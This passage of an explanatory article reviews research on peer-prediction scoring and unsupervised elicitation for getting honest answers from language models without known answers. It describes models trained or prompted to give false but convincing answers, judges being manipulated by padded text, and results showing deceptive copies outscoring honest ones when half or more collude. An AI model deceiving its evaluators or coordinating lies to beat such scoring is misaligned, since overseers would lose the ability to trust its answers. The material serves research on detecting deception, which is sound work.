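If the predictor's figures are right, a source that has solved the puzzle has an expected score of 0.18 for answering four and −0.40 for answering three. But if 90% of the other models answer three and the predictor's figures do not reflect this, the expected scores are −0.57 for the correct answer and 0.19 for the wrong one. Honesty earns a higher expected score only if the predictor accurately estimates how the models' answers are related, which is the common prior assumption again.

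Real answers are hundreds of words long, and the predictor calculates the probability of the target's exact text. Qiu and colleagues first give the predictor three earlier questions with both models' answers, to show it how the models tend to answer. They repeat the calculation for each pair of models, and no step uses the correct answer.

They prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more, if all the models share the same prior. A second theorem allows different priors but needs a large pool. It requires the number of answering models, and also the number of predictors, to be at least

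16(I + L)/ε × log[(I + L)/ε + K/δ].

Here ε is the most a model could gain by lying, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and K is the number of possible answers. I limits how strongly one answer can predict another, and L limits how far the models' beliefs can differ. With I and L both at 1, ε at 0.1 and δ at 5%, a question with four options needs nearly 1,500 models of each kind. Free text of up to 1,023 characters needs about 1.6 million. Fewer models may be enough in practice. But the main experiments used only a handful of answering models and often a single predictor, so support for the method comes from their results rather than from the theorem.

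### Repairing a deceptive model

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to repair it using peer prediction scores:

1. Four copies of the original model answered each question, one of them under instructions to deceive.
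2. A predictor with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a question formed a pair.
4. The damaged model trained on 120,000 such pairs to favour the higher-scoring answer.

This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than asking an AI judge to rate each answer from 1 to 10, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the predictor.

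The 37,079 questions came from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. All had known answers, which Qiu and colleagues used only to measure accuracy. They needed these answers to test the method, but the result provides little evidence about how it performs on questions where competent people disagree on what a correct answer is.

The task was also easier than it sounds, because three of the four answers to each question came from honest copies of the original model. The reward mostly had to steer the damaged model back towards its earlier behaviour. The same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can repair a fault introduced on purpose, but not that it can make an ordinary model more truthful.

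Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. The nearest follow-up, *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained three small models without correct answers. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points. However, the models saw each other's answers before responding, and none was deceptive. The training rule also gives the most weight to a model's own answers that least helped to predict the group's final answer, which is almost the reverse of rewarding predictive answers. The gains therefore only weakly support the reward that Qiu and colleagues propose.

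### Small predictors and large models

In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues tested whether the scores could distinguish honest copies of a model from copies told to give false but convincing answers. The models had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the predictors had between 0.135 and 7 billion. The scores distinguished the copies better as the predictor became smaller relative to the models, and still worked when the models were more than a hundred times larger. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

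Qiu and colleagues explain this result by comparing the predictor to a juror and the source to an informant. A weak juror depends on the informant's testimony more than a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone. A misleading informant therefore does more damage to the weak juror's predictions and gets a lower score.

The detailed results are less regular than this explanation suggests. The table shows how often an honest copy outscored a deceptive copy of the same model. The rate expected by chance is 50%.

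| Predictor | Qwen 7B copies | Qwen 3B copies | Qwen 1.5B copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 0.36B | 78.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 80.3% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen 3B | 44.3% | 54.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.1% | 74.6% | 80.6% |

The highest figure comes from a predictor larger than the models it scored, but the 3B predictor did worse than both the smaller and the larger ones, so something besides size must matter.

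The scores also identified correct answers less well than honest ones. With a 0.5B predictor, their correlation with correctness was 0.19. With a 7B predictor it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. A 7B judge reached 0.24, the highest of any method tested. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that does not explain the negative one. When they averaged scores and accuracy within each subject, the correlation was about 0.8 for mathematics and biology, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

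A developer with a trusted judge about as capable as the model should therefore probably use the judge. Peer prediction is more useful when no such judge exists, or when the model might learn to manipulate the judge. Two other studies support the second reason. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of inflating a score without adding information, such as inserting filler or exaggerating every claim. AI judges agreed best with human ratings but were easier to manipulate than scores based on mutual information. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) compared the two using AUC, the chance of ranking a good case above a bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After adversarial changes to the text, a mutual-information score kept an AUC above 0.70, while the judges' AUC fell to between 0.54 and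 0.67.

Deception may be easier to detect when a prompt produces it than when a model learns it in training. Qiu and colleagues therefore also tested a model from the 2024 study of chatbots that learned to mislead people, and found a similar advantage for small predictors. But critics found serious faults in that model's training, so the test is weak evidence about deception that sound training would produce.

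### When several models deceive

The guarantee of honesty covers a model that lies while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion mainly to future work, but their appendix reports what happened when one, two or three of four Llama copies were deceptive:

| Deceptive copies | Higher scores with a 7B predictor | Higher scores with a 0.36B predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | Honest copies | Honest copies |
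| Two of four | Deceptive copies | Honest copies |
| Three of four | Deceptive copies | Mixed results |

According to the appendix text, the small predictor could still detect deception when most copies were deceptive, but the plotted results for three deceptive copies are inconsistent with each other. With the larger predictor, deception was advantageous once half of the copies were deceptive.

With the small predictor, a copy that switched to deception on its own generally scored lower, whatever the others did. This offers limited reassurance, because if a developer trains one model and uses copies of it as both source and target, any new behavior will appear in all the copies at once. The copies in this test also had no way to coordinate on a particular lie. Models that coordinated this way could make each other's answers very easy to predict.

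Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large, diverse pool of models to make collusion harder. In their slides, they call this remedy and a similar one "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

### Mistakes that models share

Like doctors who trained together, honest models can reward each other for the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p and q, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

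pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, they will both accept the same false claim 1% of the time when their errors are independent, and 3.7% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped only a little. When the researchers inferred the models' verdicts from their internal activity, such pairing lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the internal activity, that share rose slightly.

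Other studies disagree about how much the choice of developer matters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. If the second pattern continues, it will become harder to find models that make different errors as models improve.

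A developer can catch some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". Two models that accept both statements must share an error. The check doesn't catch models that accept only the false statement.

### Training a model on its own labels

Unsupervised elicitation uses a related idea with a single model. In internal coherence maximisation, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a model labels a batch of statements as true or false. An algorithm searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

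α × Σ log P(label, given its item and all other labels) − number of contradictions,

where α sets how much predictability counts. For example, "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "lying is more harmless than honesty" cannot both be true. The model then trains on the labels. Qiu and colleagues look for predictability between different models' answers to the same question, whereas this method looks for it between one model's labels for different questions.

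In the first results, training on the model's own labels gave 77.0% accuracy at checking mathematics solutions, compared with 78.1% for training on correct labels. At judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, accuracy was 68.0% with the model's own labels and 65.5% with human labels. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet this way. It matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels on average, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. But another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so the comparison did not independently test which one people would prefer.

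Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including Qiu, found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the original results were less impressive than they looked. Their simpler method removed contradictions and gave the model its own predictions as examples. After fine-tuning, it achieved 91–99% of the improvement from correct labels. When they ran the original code on the helpfulness task, accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to 46%. In one of the original tests, the rule for spotting contradictions relied on the correct labels, which gave the method some of the answers.

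They also increased the training data from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples. Training on correct labels then added roughly ten percentage points of accuracy, while their unsupervised methods gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. They did not test internal coherence maximisation on the larger dataset.

A more basic problem is that coherent labels can track the wrong property. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models whether political statements were factually correct. With nearly every method they tried, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements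 as on mathematics. The study did not test the original algorithm, but it included the iterative prompting that Shrivastava and colleagues had found to work about as well. Without correct answers to check against, a developer might not notice any of these failures.

### The remaining work for human specialists

Specialists would still have to supply known answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor by testing candidates on a small set of tasks whose answers are known. Since the scores worked well in biology and badly in the humanities, a developer would need a separate set for each field. In a field like psychiatry, nobody could write a complete set, because specialists hold rival standards.

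People also have to decide what the model should aim for. Wen and colleagues tested their method on a task where the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than guessing because the model had no information about this preference. They therefore expect people to write the principles for a model and check that it interprets them as intended. A hospital that wants a chatbot to refer distressed users immediately would have to specify this, however consistent the model's judgments are.

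Qiu and colleagues suggest in their slides that specialists could also join the pool of answerers. This would represent human preferences in the scores and make it harder for models to collude. Computing the scores takes fairly little computation. Scoring two 8B models on 37,000 questions takes 20–80 hours on a graphics processor, while an AI judge takes 10–30 hours to score a single 8B model. But the developer would have to pay the specialists to answer carefully and without copying a chatbot, which again raises the problem of how to pay for answers that cannot be checked.

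Knowledge that only one specialist has would still go unrewarded, as the slides acknowledge, so a developer would have to pay for it separately.
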